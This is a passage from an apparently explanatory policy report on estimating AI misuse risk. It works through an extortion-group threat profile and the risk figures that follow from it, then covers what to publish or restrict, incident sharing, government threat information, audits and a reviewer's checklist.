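| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 4 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.043 | 0.078 |
| Bottleneck | Step 2, initial access | Step 3, movement inside the network |
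| Expected harm from 200 groups | $17 million a year | $62 million a year |

The group's skill scores stay the same even though its attacks now look more professional. If the developer raised the scores, it would recruit more capable people for its next trial and no longer measure how much the software helps beginners.

The number of attempts doubles on the assumption that initial access used to take half of the group's time. In a similar example from NIST, automating a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time allows 25% more attacks. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that take less time may attract more attackers.

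If the groups are using this developer's model, its release has added the extra $45 million in harm, which is far above the $20 million limit. If they are using someone else's, the $62 million becomes the new baseline. The developer still has to recalculate its capability threshold, because better help at step 3 would now benefit more attempts. The threshold falls from a 43% chance of success at step 3 to about 26%. In the earlier trial, 39% of teams using the model reached the files, which is just below the old threshold but well above the new one.

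One report isn't enough evidence that all 200 groups have automated this step. If only a tenth of them have, the extra harm is $4.5 million and the limit at step 3 is about 38%, still slightly below the trial result. The developer should treat the estimates for these two cases as a range until it has better evidence. It should also repeat the trial with the new software, concentrate on step 3, and check whether its safeguards still delay an attacker who has an agent to do the retrying. The 32-step simulated network attack is now also a relevant test for this group, because the group has the ready-made software.

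### What to publish and what to restrict

Sharing a revised profile could help other developers and the companies that criminals target, but some of its details could also help attackers. NIST gives two lists of examples for chemical and biological risks and advises developers to decide case by case what to share.

| May be useful to share publicly | May be better to share with a limited group |
|---|---|
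| The general framework for writing scenarios or profiles | Detailed scenarios or profiles |
| Broad categories of threat actor | Risk estimates for specific scenarios |
| The dimensions used to assess actors' capabilities | New risk pathways found during the assessment |
| The factors used to prioritise scenarios | Detailed routes to acquiring a chemical or biological weapon |
| The general method of estimating risk | Detailed routes to harm, including steps in the attack |
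| How the developer found and organised its experts | Information about specific pathogens |

Applying the second list strictly to extortion would restrict most of the criminal group's profile. That would be excessive, because criminals already know their own budgets, and a company that learns that most attempts now end at step 3 can strengthen its internal defences. NIST's cyber appendix favours more openness and suggests publishing the full analysis where possible. The developer should still withhold the patterns that trigger its monitoring and any route it has found that nobody has yet used. The stricter lists make sense for biology, since society can't quickly repair a weakness in the human body.

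Developers should also share verified incidents, because one group may use several companies' models and each company sees only part of the operation. NIST suggests that developers define which events they will report, use a common format, and send the reports to incident databases and other developers. Anthropic thinks the GTG-1002 campaign reflects how attackers use other leading models too, but it can see only Claude usage, so other developers would have to check their own records to confirm this.

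### Actor information from governments

For chemical and biological threats, NIST expects developers to contribute their understanding of what their models can do. Government agencies can supply suitable threat profiles and explain what affects an actor's chance of success and how new capabilities would affect different kinds of actor. Their help is especially useful for state weapons programmes, which a developer can't observe. For extortion, police could provide better figures on how many groups there are and how often victims pay.

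Secret information is hard to check, however. Staff without security clearance can't challenge it, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer has understood it correctly. A government may also leave out its own intelligence services, which other countries could reasonably regard as threat actors. The developer should say which parts of a profile rely on government information and, where it can, compare them with an independent source.

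### Registries and audits

Zhang proposes outside audits modeled on quality-management certification. The auditor, who could read material that the public can't, would review the actor descriptions in a developer's safety policy whenever they change, and would review the tests at each major model release. The public registry of profiles would also show which kinds of actor the tests had covered.

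Attackers would learn little from the scores themselves. Reading that a developer tested for misuse by five people with $10,000, for example, wouldn't help them. The map of gaps is riskier, because it could show that nobody had tested for, say, a patient group with a paid insider. Zhang suggests redacting some dual-use information but doesn't say who would decide what to redact.

The developer could avoid most of this risk by giving the auditor a sealed copy of the full profile before testing and publishing only the date, the broad type of actor and the scores. The auditor would later check whether the developer had changed the profile after seeing the results. The developer could keep gaps private until it had tested for them or a fixed deadline had passed. The deadline would stop it from using secrecy to ignore them.

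Policy changes, model releases and serious misuse reports should each trigger an audit, and so should a year without an audit. Zhang argues that the first two triggers would leave no gap in which practice could drift, but criminals can change their methods while the developer changes nothing. In the extortion example, the automation of initial access lowers the acceptable limit at step 3, yet it would not prompt an audit under either of those triggers.

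### A reviewer's checklist

- Does the profile describe the actor, every task, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm?
- Which real cases has the developer compared with its profiles, and which of them fit none?
- Whose users do the misuse reports cover, and how many similar users might the company have missed?
- Has the actor's bottleneck moved since the last tests?
- Did the developer record each part of its risk estimate before release, and how do those figures compare with what happened?
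- Who owns the profile, when did they last revise it, and can they reopen a release decision?
- What has the developer withheld, and has anyone outside the company read it?
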